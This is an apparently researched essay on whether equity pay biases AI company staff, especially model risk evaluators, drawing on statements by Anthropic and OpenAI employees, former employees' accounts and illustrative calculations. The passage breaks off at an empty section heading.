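In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had spent almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He wrote that technology like Anthropic's had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also acknowledged that holding equity might make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company's business. Scholl asked him why he felt comfortable taking the equity.

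Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, especially for the company's leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence. He said equity could bias what people believe about a model's safety, or lead them to choose what was best for shareholders over what they knew was best for the world. He thought refusing the equity would do much to solve both problems, though a cash salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble.

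He took the shares anyway because of the amount of money. He could give much of it away, but he said he also wanted some for himself, for security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He planned to live so that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or its shares lost value, and to reconsider if his role or influence changed.

This plan's weakness is that giving up the shares becomes harder as they grow in value. Anthropic's latest valuation was $183 billion when Carlsmith announced his move and about $1.5 trillion, counting options and other promised shares, when it listed a year later. Even allowing for new shares issued in between, giving up the same grant would now cost him several times as much. He would also be deciding whether his equity had biased him when it might already have done so. A rule written when an employee joins would avoid this, such as a promise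 to give up all equity on taking any role that can block a release.

### "I don't notice this"

Drake Thomas, who works on the early training of Anthropic's models, said in the discussion that his own equity hardly affects his decisions. When he argues inside the company for something that would be commercially costly, he doesn't notice his shares influencing him and isn't sure he has ever thought about them then. He added that if money drove his decisions, he would put much more effort into reducing his taxes. He has also made a legally binding pledge to give half his equity to charity, which he found an easy decision.

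Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so Thomas not thinking about his shares is poor evidence that they don't influence him. The experiments on motivated reasoning support this objection, since participants generally believed their own biased judgements. Thomas accepted that outsiders had no strong reason to believe him, but remained confident that he was right about himself.

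The binding pledge is better evidence than his introspection because it cost him something. It suggests he would give up a lot of money for a cause he believed in. But like the invented engineer whose expected loss was $4,200, he probably cannot block a release, so the share price gives him little reason to stay silent. His experience is weaker evidence about how an evaluator whose verdict could delay a model would act.

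Thomas thinks social pressures distort his judgement far more than equity does. He mentions his social circle, a secure and prestigious job, and the appeal of being among people who know what is going on. He guesses that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affects a person's views on these questions at least ten times as much as equity.

He may be right. The law students in Spamann's experiment came to favour the side they represented with no money at stake, and the OpenAI staff letter seems to have owed much to peer pressure. But if financial and social pressure both matter, a company can reduce one without waiting to solve the other, and pay is much easier to change. A commenter in the thread argued for addressing both, saying that Anthropic staff should refuse equity and also have a plan for dealing with their colleagues' influence.

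Someone else in the discussion suggested that a person who cares more about money than about human survival is the wrong person for the job. The reply was that anyone is unlikely to face such a stark choice, because it will rarely be obvious that survival depends on a particular decision, and even honourable people can rationalise their decisions when the evidence is unclear.

### Whose warning is more believable?

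The most serious objection to paying evaluators in cash is that their warnings might then persuade fewer people. A commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argued that colleagues have more reason to take a warning seriously if the evaluator owns shares, because they can see that giving it costs the evaluator money. Paying evaluators differently from everyone else might also make them seem like a rival camp rather than part of the same team. The commenter still favoured cash on balance.

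In a hypothetical example, a company develops 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous. Evaluators with shares want to be very sure before they speak, so they warn about 60 of the dangerous models and 45 of the safe ones. Evaluators paid in cash speak up more readily and warn about 90 dangerous models and 135 safe ones.

| | Evaluators with shares | Evaluators paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 105 | 225 |
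| Warnings that are correct | 57% | 40% |
| Dangerous models that draw no warning | 40 | 10 |
| Share of models without a warning that are dangerous | 4.5% | 1.3% |

Given these figures, colleagues are right to give more weight to a warning from an evaluator with shares. But they should also be less reassured when that evaluator raises no concern, because evaluators with shares let through four times as many dangerous models as those without. This matters to a company that releases every model its evaluators don't warn about, because it treats their silence as evidence that a model is safe.

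The larger number of false alarms is a drawback. If managers tire of them and start to ignore warnings, the company could release more dangerous models than before. This is why the same commenter asked how much of the problem comes from evaluators staying silent and how much from colleagues ignoring them.

Another participant thought this was backwards. Evaluators should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then take steps it agreed to in advance, so it shouldn't matter how loyal the evaluators seem or how much they have sacrificed. The first commenter agreed in principle but didn't expect companies to work that well in practice.

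Such rules are also hard to write. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, was asked in an interview when the company should stop development. Speaking only for himself, he said that no single test result could settle it. If it was unclear whether a powerful model was trying to do harm, he would ask the policy staff whether stopping would persuade governments or other companies to act. The decision would therefore depend partly on people who never test models, and the company might have to pay them in cash too.

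The effect of shares on an evaluator's credibility also depends on the audience. In the discussion of Carlsmith's move, one commenter said that outsiders struggle to tell what is in a company's interest, and that many dismiss warnings of extinction as advertising. An evaluator with no shares is more credible to them. Inside the company, holding shares may help, because the evaluator can tell colleagues that a decision will cost everyone money, including the evaluator. Thomas doubted that refusing equity would improve Carlsmith's judgement, but agreed that Carlsmith in particular might have done better to refuse it because of how it would look.

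### Giving the shares away

Pledging shares to charity might seem to remove an employee's conflict of interest without changing their pay, because they no longer expect to spend the proceeds. Anthropic encourages such pledges by adding shares of its own. According to Thomas, relatively early employees can pledge up to half their equity, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Later employees can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one share for each one pledged. The terms changed sometime between mid-2024 and early 2025, so at least 80% of current staff are probably on the less generous ones.

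The table shows what happens to an employee with $10 million in equity who pledges as much as the match covers, and what a 30% fall in the share price would then cost.

| | No pledge | A quarter, matched one for one | Half, matched three for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee keeps | $10 million | $7.5 million | $5 million |
| Charity gets, including the match | Nothing | $5 million | $20 million |
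| Employee's loss if shares fall 30% | $3 million | $2.25 million | $1.5 million |
| Charity's loss if shares fall 30% | Nothing | $1.5 million | $6 million |

On the older terms, the pledge halves the employee's personal loss but puts $6 million of charitable money at risk. An employee who values a dollar for charity at least a quarter as much as a dollar of their own therefore has at least as much reason as before to want a high share price.

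Nearly everyone who willingly pledges under a three-for-one match should value a dollar for charity at 25 cents or more of their own money, because they give up $1 so that charity gets $4. With a one-for-one match, the threshold is 50 cents. Tax relief and the wish to look generous could lead people who care less about the charity to pledge. Without those incentives, a pledge replaces a private reason to want a high valuation with a charitable reason that is at least as strong.

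Wanting money for charity is probably less dangerous in one respect than wanting it for oneself. An employee who knows that a model is unsafe would find it hard to justify hiding this to fund malaria treatment, because the model might kill the people the money was meant to help. But motivated reasoning requires only that a person wants a particular conclusion. Wanting it for other people's sake may even make the bias harder to notice, since there is no selfish motive to feel guilty about.

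Thomas acknowledges that pledged money is still a source of bias, but argues that his own pledge makes little difference. Other employees are giving far larger sums to causes like the ones he supports, so he had about 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed before he pledged anything.

This is a good defence of his pledge but a problem for Scholl's proposal, because it would apply equally to an evaluator with no shares. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, cites an estimate that Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledge, would be worth roughly $136 billion at the listing price of $83. The recently hired evaluator, whose unfavourable verdict had a 50% chance of lowering the share price by 5%, had an expected loss of $200,000. The expected loss to charity would be $3.4 billion, 17,000 times as much, and paying him in cash would not reduce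 it.

Much of that money belongs to the company's Public Benefit Fund, which received about 847 million shares, or 5% of the company. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a set baseline. Canelakes reports that the first such rise would come at about $124.50 a share, when 2% of the company would be worth around $42 billion. An evaluator who cares about global poverty could find it painful to delay a model just before the price reached that level.

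Staff will feel this more strongly if they care about the causes and expect the money to arrive. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, quotes the philosopher Peter Singer calling the windfall a "once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, they may put the shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying the money out.

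About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme, but they have pledged only about $23 billion of stock at $95 a share, according to the estimate Canelakes cites. That is about 9% of the roughly $265 billion that staff hold at that price. Even if pledges removed the conflict of interest completely, staff would still keep more than 90% of their equity.

### The founders' 80%

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven cofounders had promised to give away much more, 80% of their wealth each, and cited a Forbes estimate of about $3.7 billion per founder. By the listing, each held about $19.9 billion in shares. A founder who keeps the promise will still have around $4 billion, which is more than the January estimate of their entire fortune.

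The founders can also withdraw their pledges, so they may still have a private interest in all of their shares. Anthropic's registration statement describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and Canelakes notes that the founders have not settled when they will give, how much or to whom. Thomas's pledge is legally binding, so he couldn't keep that half of his equity even if he changed his mind.

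The pledge is weak protection against a conflict of interest because it would fail if someone wanted money more than expected, which is when protection is needed. This doesn't mean the founders are insincere, and people worth $4 billion may care little about the next billion.

Donating shares ends the conflict over them if the charity sells them at once, because a later fall in the share price can't reduce the charity's cash. But a charity that expects the shares to rise may prefer to keep them, and so may the employee who advises the fund that holds them.

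Some staff have increased their exposure to the company. Thomas believes that many people who sold shares at earlier opportunities used the money to exercise more stock options, because doing so has tax advantages that could greatly increase how much they can later donate.

The matched shares also come at the expense of other shareholders. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors included a non-cash expense for this giving. Some of the money may also go to organisations that study AI risk. These organisations would then have a reason to want a high share price, so outsiders might have less trust in their warnings about AI or their praise of Anthropic.

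### Paying everyone in cash

If a company paid all its staff in cash, evaluators would have no reason to feel separate from their colleagues, and nobody else would have shares to protect. In Bénabou's model of shared denial, each person's reluctance to face bad news depends on what everyone else does, which is a reason to change pay across the whole company. One commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* said they would feel far more comfortable if no technical or policy staff at AI companies had a share in the profits.

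The obvious objection is the expense. Another commenter estimated in 2024 that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for 1,000 people would cost about $600 million a year. For Anthropic's staff of more than 5,000, the same calculation gives at least $3 billion. These figures are rough, because grants have probably grown since 2024 and some staff earn less than engineers do.

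Cash payments would have been a heavy burden in 2024 for companies that were already losing billions. They look more affordable for Anthropic after its listing raised $81.3 billion, although the company would have to make them every year. Recruitment may be the bigger obstacle. Someone who expects the share price to double will value $600,000 in shares much more than $600,000 in cash, and will prefer a rival that offers shares. A company that switched alone could lose many such people, and it would also lose the influence that unvested shares give it over those who stay.

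### Paying only the evaluators in cash

Scholl's own version is much cheaper. Replacing the equity of 100 evaluators at $600,000 each would cost $60 million a year. Paying cash might also attract better candidates for this job, because people who doubt that the company will thrive lose nothing by taking it.

The company would have to decide who counts as an evaluator. If it included only the people who run the tests, the managers who act on the results would still hold shares. A commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* thought the company should define these roles anyway, but warned that separate pay would make people more reluctant to move into or out of them. An engineer who moved into evaluation while the share price was rising might watch former colleagues become much richer. The evaluation team could then lose the people who best understand the models.

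Carlsmith distinguished paying safety staff the same total amount in cash from paying them less. He was concerned that lower pay would make safety work less attractive than work on making models more capable, especially to good researchers who care somewhat about safety but also about money. He assumed that AI companies at the time did not pay all their staff, or even just their safety staff, entirely in cash.

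Cash pay also leaves evaluators with the shares they already own. An evaluator with the median stake of about $10 million would still care about the share price after switching to a cash salary. To remove the conflict, the company would also have to buy those shares.

### Refusing or selling shares

An employee can refuse equity without waiting for the company to change its rules. On the 2024 estimate, someone earning $850,000 would give up about $570,000 a year. Carlsmith was unsure whether safety staff should face informal pressure to do this, since their colleagues would face none. Voluntary refusal also tends to leave shares with the people whose judgement they could most easily affect, because those who care least about money are the most likely to refuse them.

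Selling shares is less of a sacrifice, because the employee keeps the money. Scholl asked Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, whether he was trying to convert equity into cash. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused. Karnofsky answered that people would have to decide for themselves how to weigh his conflict of interest. He added that he had publicly said he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him. He also said that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the equity.

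That answer is reasonable. Advocating policies that would cost him money is some evidence that he doesn't just say whatever suits his interests. But it doesn't show what he would have advocated if he held no equity, and he might have wanted even stricter policies.

The lock-up and vesting limit what Anthropic's staff can sell for now. A company that wanted its evaluators to have no stake could buy their shares at the market price on a date set in advance, so that nobody could time a sale around a test result. If 50 evaluators held $20 million each, the purchase would cost $1 billion. The company could also replace unvested grants with cash due on the same dates. Together, these steps would end the evaluators' interest in the share price, but they would still lose any unpaid cash if the company dismissed them before it was due.

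They would then have to invest the proceeds. Scholl thinks people with influence over risk assessment should ideally avoid other AI-related shares too, but he accepts that this is difficult when AI makes up so much of the stock market. He considers avoiding those shares less important, because an employee usually has much more influence over the value of their own company.

### Keeping shareholders out of the decision

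Under recusal, people with a conflict of interest keep their shares but take no part in the decision. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation contained a limited rule of this kind in March 2025. Thomas, who got a copy from the state of Delaware, quotes a clause that gives the chief executive an extra vote when the board is tied, except on matters where the chief executive has a conflict of interest.

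Recusal is practical when only a few people have a conflict, but it works badly for a decision to release a model, because almost everyone at the company who understands the model also owns shares. If they all withdrew, almost nobody qualified would be left to decide. The company would first need some evaluators without shares, as Scholl proposes.

Other fields often solve this by having an outsider make the judgement. American auditors cannot own shares in the companies they audit, and the Food and Drug Administration restricts what its staff can own in the industries it regulates. Auditors and regulators also have a different employer, so they don't work alongside colleagues who are getting rich from the product they are judging. The rules don't remove every conflict, since companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

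The trustees who can elect most of Anthropic's board have no money at stake either. But they depend on information from inside the company, and if an evaluator with shares explains away a bad result, they may never learn that a decision was needed.

A commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* thought the proposal was so easy to carry out that whether companies adopted it would reveal something about their motives. But a refusal would not reveal much, since a company could sincerely worry about recruiting good evaluators. A company would reveal more by letting each evaluator choose between shares and cash of equal value, then publishing how many chose cash. This would cost little and would show how many evaluators wanted a financial stake in the company whose models they were judging.

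## Researchers who left, and what they did with their shares

Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh left OpenAI or Anthropic between 2024 and 2026 and then publicly criticised the company they had left. All four gave up equity or put it at risk. They no longer depend on those companies for a salary, so they can speak more freely about what keeps staff quiet. Some former staff mention money, but most put more weight on the race between AI companies.

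### Refusing OpenAI's terms

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, when he resigned because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. Christian reports in *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company* that OpenAI at the time asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. After Vox revealed these terms, the company said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so.

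OpenAI's terms had made silence the price of keeping shares that staff had already earned, so resigning did not free them to speak.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He wrote on LessWrong that the equity would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth, and The New York Times put its value at about $1.7 million. By these figures, his family would probably have had roughly $300,000 left without it.

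Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, according to New York Magazine's October 2026 interviews with eight former staff of AI companies, which *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarised for Chinese readers. But he didn't know he would keep it when he refused to sign. Christian reports that Kokotajlo had publicly confirmed that he had to surrender the equity to leave without signing. His refusal is therefore as good a sign of sincerity as if he had lost it all.

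People who left OpenAI later knew that he had kept his shares, so they had less reason to fear losing their own by criticizing the company. Their criticism is therefore weaker evidence of what they would sacrifice to speak, and the old exit terms are less likely to explain any silence.

Saunders, who had worked on how to control future AI systems, signed OpenAI's agreement and later spoke out anyway, saying that this put equity worth millions of dollars at risk. In August 2024 he and Kokotajlo wrote to the sponsor of a Californian bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. They said that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). By then the company had promised not to cancel anyone's equity, so the letter carried less financial risk than their first public statements.

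Under OpenAI's written terms, an employee risked less money by signing the agreement and then speaking out than by refusing to sign. Someone with $2 million in vested equity who refused could expect to lose all of it. If he signed, spoke out and faced a one-in-four chance that the company would enforce the agreement, his expected loss would be $500,000, plus the worry of having broken a contract. Saunders may have signed because of the money, but he may also have had no plans to speak out at the time.

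OpenAI's promise didn't fully protect either man, because the company could still have kept a critic out of its tender offers and made his equity very hard to sell.

### Leaving Anthropic before the shares vested

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later with a post that more than 115 million people viewed. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that Anthropic's shares begin to vest after six months, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

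He was responding to the suspicion that warnings of extinction are advertising, because a technology that could end the world sounds valuable. Giving up his Anthropic shares is a good reply to that suspicion.

The amount he gave up is harder to estimate. Suppose his grant was worth $4 million over four years, with an eighth vesting at six months. By resigning two months before that, he gave up $500,000 and the chance to earn the other $3.5 million by staying on. The $500,000 better measures how urgently he wanted to speak, because anyone who resigns gives up shares that would have vested later. He would have reached six months in November, which turned out to be the month Anthropic went public.

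Coxon also still had equity in OpenAI. On a standard schedule, most of his first grant would have vested by the time he moved, and he may have been able to sell some of it in the October 2025 tender offer. He was probably much more financially secure than a new graduate who left Anthropic after four months.

His OpenAI equity also gives him a possible interest in damaging Anthropic, a competitor. He told Mills that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia of OpenAI", a remark that suits an OpenAI shareholder. But in his resignation post he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, and he was arguably harder on OpenAI, whose staff, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) includes the post and reports that two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic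 agreed with parts of it.

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a team that built research infrastructure, and left in about August 2026. If he had a standard four-year grant, a little under half of it had vested by then, and he lost the rest. He set out his criticism in an open letter a week after the listing.

| | Equity at risk | What put it at risk | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
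| Kokotajlo | About $1.7 million in vested OpenAI equity | Refusing to sign on leaving | He kept it |
| Saunders | Millions of dollars in vested OpenAI equity | Speaking after he had signed | OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity |
| Coxon | His whole Anthropic grant | Leaving after four months | He lost it, but still held OpenAI equity |
| Zarkesh | The unvested part of his Anthropic equity | Leaving after about 22 months | He lost it, on normal terms |

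Only Kokotajlo and Saunders risked losing shares because of what they said. Coxon and Zarkesh would have lost the same equity by resigning without mentioning AI risk. Their departures show that unvested shares did not keep them in their jobs, which is slightly different from showing that shares did not keep them quiet.

### What former staff say about money

Kokotajlo has come close to saying that pay distorts belief. He told Goldman that which views seem reasonable inside an AI company depends on what the majority thinks and on its staff's incentives. He found it unsurprising that companies had decided it would be good for humanity if they won the race, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized".

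Kokotajlo's description of the people who stayed fits Bénabou's model, in which one person's denial makes denial more attractive to others. But his word "incentives" covers promotion and status as well as shares, and he can't observe their motives much better than other outsiders can.

Ivan Vendrov, a former Anthropic employee, writes in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026) that a "fear-greed complex" paralysed him there three years earlier and has since spread across the San Francisco Bay Area. Few former employees admit to greed so openly, but the phrase doesn't separate the greed from the fear. His criticism is mostly that people at Anthropic will generally do whatever increases its power, as long as it doesn't make them look like the bad guys.

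On 9 November 2026, Coxon spoke to about 200 people at Stanford University in a conversation with Rob Reich, a political scientist who advises California's governor on AI. Grayson (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* that Coxon said AI companies want to go as fast as possible because they are "financial entities". He thought the companies talked about slowing down only to appease their employees and prevent a mass exodus.

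If Coxon is right about this, many employees want a slowdown even though it would probably make their shares less valuable. If money had already made staff complacent, managers would have no reason to appease them. That counts against the idea that equity has changed what most employees believe, though Coxon was guessing at the managers' reasons.

He told the audience that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, whom he described as another adviser to President Trump, "only say things that benefit their stock price". The accusation is unproven, but what both men say can affect government policy, and they have much more reason to think about the share price than an engineer does.

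People interviewed by New York Magazine gave other reasons for staying. 不懂经 lists salary, equity, computing power, inside information, colleagues and a sense of identity among the things that tie researchers to an AI company. One person compared leaving to giving up a nationality. Kokotajlo recalled another researcher telling him that he was nobody now, and asking who would protect him. For Coxon, staying was a way to cope with feeling powerless, because he could at least watch the next model being trained.

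Employees would still have most of these ties to a company that paid them only in cash. An engineer might stay quiet to keep her shares or to keep her place among the people who know what is coming, and she would behave the same way in either case.

### Plenty of argument inside the companies

Former staff describe workplaces where people spoke up. Kokotajlo tried to change OpenAI from within, and found its leaders very good at listening to everyone, agreeing and then doing nothing. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff debated the company's direction at length and wrote essays to make their case. He said someone there could tell a colleague, in a friendly enough way, that the company was about to ruin the world, and then both would hang up.

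These accounts are evidence that people inside the companies were not deliberately staying silent, at least about the general danger. They are weaker evidence about silence on specific findings that might stop a release, where equity would have more influence.

David Robinson worked closer to such decisions than Kokotajlo or Coxon did. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he led work on its framework for handling severe risks and was responsible for the safety reports on twelve model releases. In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, which 不懂经 also summarises, he criticised a culture of constant sprinting, in which he and his colleagues went from one release to the next with hardly any time to consider fundamental changes.

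On this account, OpenAI's risk evaluators mainly lacked time, so paying them in cash instead of shares would not have made them much more effective. The hurry may have a financial cause, since a company that releases models faster can earn more and attract investors. But that pressure comes from the company's need for money, and would have existed even if Robinson and his team had owned no shares.

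### Zarkesh and the need to stay ahead

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) starts from Anthropic's founding premise, which he considers sincere, that the people developing the most powerful AI should understand its risks and be willing to make sacrifices to avoid them. He writes that he did not fully recognise his own motivated reasoning until he left, and he traces it to the belief that the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead of its rivals.

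Anyone who accepts that premise, and thinks Anthropic fits the description better than its rivals, has an altruistic reason to keep it in the lead. A safety measure that might make Anthropic lose its lead then seems bad for the whole world, and staff demand very strong reasons before accepting it. Zarkesh says this gradually disturbed him. He thinks it helps explain how Anthropic went from doubting whether it should research ways to make models more capable to seeing progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. The company also dropped a commitment to pause such research unilaterally under certain conditions.

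The argument depends on the rivals being worse. If OpenAI were more responsible than Anthropic's staff believed, the staff would find it harder to justify their own work. They therefore have a reason to keep a low opinion of OpenAI, whatever the evidence. Zarkesh thinks people who see themselves as altruists find this especially hard to escape, because they would have to consider whether work they are proud of has made the world worse.

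This is the same process as in the experiments on bias, but the motive is a wish to be a good person. Paying an Anthropic researcher in cash would not remove that wish. It might even make things worse if giving up the shares made her more certain that her motives were pure.

Other people who left Anthropic describe something similar. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2024, and has since left. In the New York Magazine interviews, he said that OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks and needed its competitors to be evil. Kokotajlo called the general pattern "moral debt", in which a company gains power by doing something dangerous and promises to use that power for good later.

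These witnesses agree, but they are not fully independent. Zarkesh wrote after the others had spoken, and after spending three months talking to hundreds of people in AI companies, safety organisations and the press. He could have picked up the explanation from them.

A former employee would also find it less embarrassing to say he cared too much about saving the world than to admit that $10 million had clouded his judgement, and he might not even know that it had. If both motives were at work, former staff would probably report the altruistic one more often.

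### Telling the race from the shares

An employee would usually make the same choice from either motive. Anything that keeps Anthropic ahead of OpenAI is also likely to be good for Anthropic's shares, so an employee who favours it could be acting from either one.

An enforceable limit on every AI company could leave the companies in roughly the same order but make all of them less valuable, because investors expect rapid progress. Employees' reactions to such a limit would therefore be better evidence of their motives. An employee who worries only about irresponsible rivals should welcome it, while one who is protecting her shares should look for reasons to oppose it.

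Coxon has proposed a limit of this kind, which would allow no more than 5% of AI computing to go to training new models. Any real proposal, however, favours some companies over others. Zarkesh gives the example of a scheme based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI had recently published these figures for its models. He called this an "olive branch", but thought the company might also expect to do well under such a scheme. He fears that Anthropic will find reasonable objections to almost any proposal, and that even its staff will struggle to separate those objections from their competitive interests.

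Another test is how staff respond when rivals change their behavior. If Anthropic's staff become more willing to slow down as OpenAI becomes more open, fear of OpenAI was probably a large part of their motivation, because their interest in the share price would give them no reason to change their minds.

Some of Anthropic's recent decisions are hard to explain by a desire to keep its lead or protect the value of its shares. Zarkesh credits the company with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next major pretraining run and moving many researchers from capabilities work to safety work. The delay risked both the lead and the share value, yet Anthropic chose it while nearly everyone there held equity. Neither motive prevented the delay, though either may have shortened it.

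### Sincere people can be wrong

Giving up money is good evidence that someone means what they say, but not that they are right about AI. When Goldman reported Kokotajlo's concerns in 2024, prominent researchers including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the danger was overhyped and that AI as capable as people was decades away. Only evidence about the technology could settle that disagreement, however much each side had sacrificed.

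Goertzel (2026), a longtime AI researcher, attacks the popular account of Coxon's resignation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere but says Coxon had it before joining either company. In Goertzel's view, Coxon already belonged to a movement worried about AI and deliberately chose when to go public.

Goertzel means this as a criticism, but if Coxon was already afraid of AI when he joined OpenAI, about three years of holding its equity did not remove the fear. That is evidence against motivated reasoning in his case. It is weaker evidence about colleagues who arrived without a firm opinion and would have been easier to influence.

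Coxon told New York Magazine that his work had at first felt much like other mathematical research, and that he could leave the larger questions to others. He became afraid of training the next models only when he considered what they might be able to do. A person can believe in a danger for years without giving it much thought, and a comfortable income or interesting work may make that easier.

### The people nobody interviews

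Former staff who speak in public are a small and unusual group. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that OpenAI had employed about 30 people to work on the long-term safety of advanced AI and that only about 16 remained. He thought people were "individually giving up". Goldman names ten people who had left and gives a public reason for only one, Jan Leike, who said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The others may have explained themselves elsewhere, kept quiet to protect their equity, or just wanted a different job.

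Counting only the people who speak out can make money seem unimportant even when it keeps many others quiet. Suppose a company employs 100 worried people, half with $1 million in unvested shares and half with $10 million. Ten people in the first group resign and speak out, as do two in the second. That is 20% of those with less to lose, compared with 4% of those with more. But the public sees only 12 people who gave up an average of $2.5 million each, and may conclude that money doesn't stop anyone.

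If the most worried employees resign, the average level of worry among staff falls even though nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who surveyed OpenAI's staff before and after the departures of 2024 might wrongly conclude that rising share prices had made employees less worried.

Leaving can also bias people. Someone who has given up a well-paid job has a strong reason to believe the decision was right, and it seems more right if the old employer looks bad. New friends can influence their views too. Zarkesh says his views shifted surprisingly far during three months of conversations outside Anthropic. That may be because he escaped his colleagues' influence, as he believes, or because he came under the influence of other people, some of whom were already critical of the company.

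### Critics who still own shares

Former staff often keep a financial interest in the company they criticise. If Kokotajlo still holds his OpenAI equity, it could now be worth several times what it was when he left. OpenAI's share sale that winter valued the company at $80 billion to $86 billion, and Nolan reports that it now hopes to list at more than $1 trillion. The company has issued new shares since the sale, so the value of each share would have grown by less than the valuation. Kokotajlo would then have a strong financial reason to speak well of OpenAI, but he continues to criticise it.

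Andrew Ho, another former OpenAI researcher, has publicly argued that his own shares are overpriced, though he would lose money if buyers came to agree with him. According to *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026), he left after eight months because he had come to think that AI companies were tremendously overvalued, and he still had about $700,000 in OpenAI equity.

Ho's complaint is about what investors are paying, not the danger of AI, but he had the same reason to keep quiet as someone with a safety concern. Ho and Kokotajlo, like the invented engineer, were unlikely to change the share price much, so their cases provide little evidence about a risk evaluator whose verdict could delay a release.

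A listener can still give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's holdings. Kokotajlo's and Coxon's criticisms of OpenAI both do, and so does Zarkesh's praise for OpenAI's openness if he kept his vested Anthropic shares. Coxon's criticism of Anthropic does so less clearly, because he owns shares in its main rival.

Records from before these people left would be better evidence than their recollections. Coxon says Anthropic's staff argue in written essays, which presumably have dates. Anyone with access to the essays could check whether people who later resigned had raised the same concerns while their shares were vesting, and whether those who stayed became less critical as their stakes grew. The check could also cover employees who never spoke in public, whose opinions are otherwise almost impossible to study.

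## Staff who warned in public while still holding shares

Current employees who have warned in public are the best evidence against the idea that equity keeps staff quiet. In September 2026, three researchers then working at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone. At the time, the company reportedly hoped to list its shares as early as mid-October, about five weeks later, though the listing slipped to November.

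### The three who agreed with Coxon

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend. Within a day of Coxon's resignation post, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of that within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that studies how to oversee AI systems, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

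Marks said he was speaking for himself, not the company. He thought developers carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, Nolan reports. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

These reports don't give the size of the three men's stakes, but the median Anthropic employee held a little over $10 million at the listing. A warning that lowered the share price by 1% would cost someone with that much about $100,000. Hubinger had more reason than most to think his words might matter to investors, because he was describing unfinished work at his own company and he runs the research that is supposed to finish it. That puts him closer to a risk evaluator than to the invented engineer with no say over releases.

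Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, owning shares has not made senior staff complacent, even though they often own more than junior colleagues do. At Anthropic, however, wealth has depended more on joining early than on rank. Senior staff may also see more alarming evidence, which could outweigh any reassuring effect of their shares.

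Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent put a 10% chance on people losing control of advanced AI, with extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Hubinger's estimate makes him at least as worried as that, even though he works for a company that pays in equity. If most of his colleagues were as worried, that would be strong evidence against motivated reasoning. But people who volunteer such an opinion in public are probably more worried than those who don't.

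The three statements were not independent either. Lichtenberg describes research on information cascades, in which people adopt a position once they see enough others take it. Coxon, who had already resigned, spoke first. Marks and Benton could then see that Hubinger, a senior colleague, had agreed with him, and Anthropic would have found it awkward to dismiss all three in the same week. Hubinger's statement is therefore the most informative of the three.

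### A petition and a rebellion

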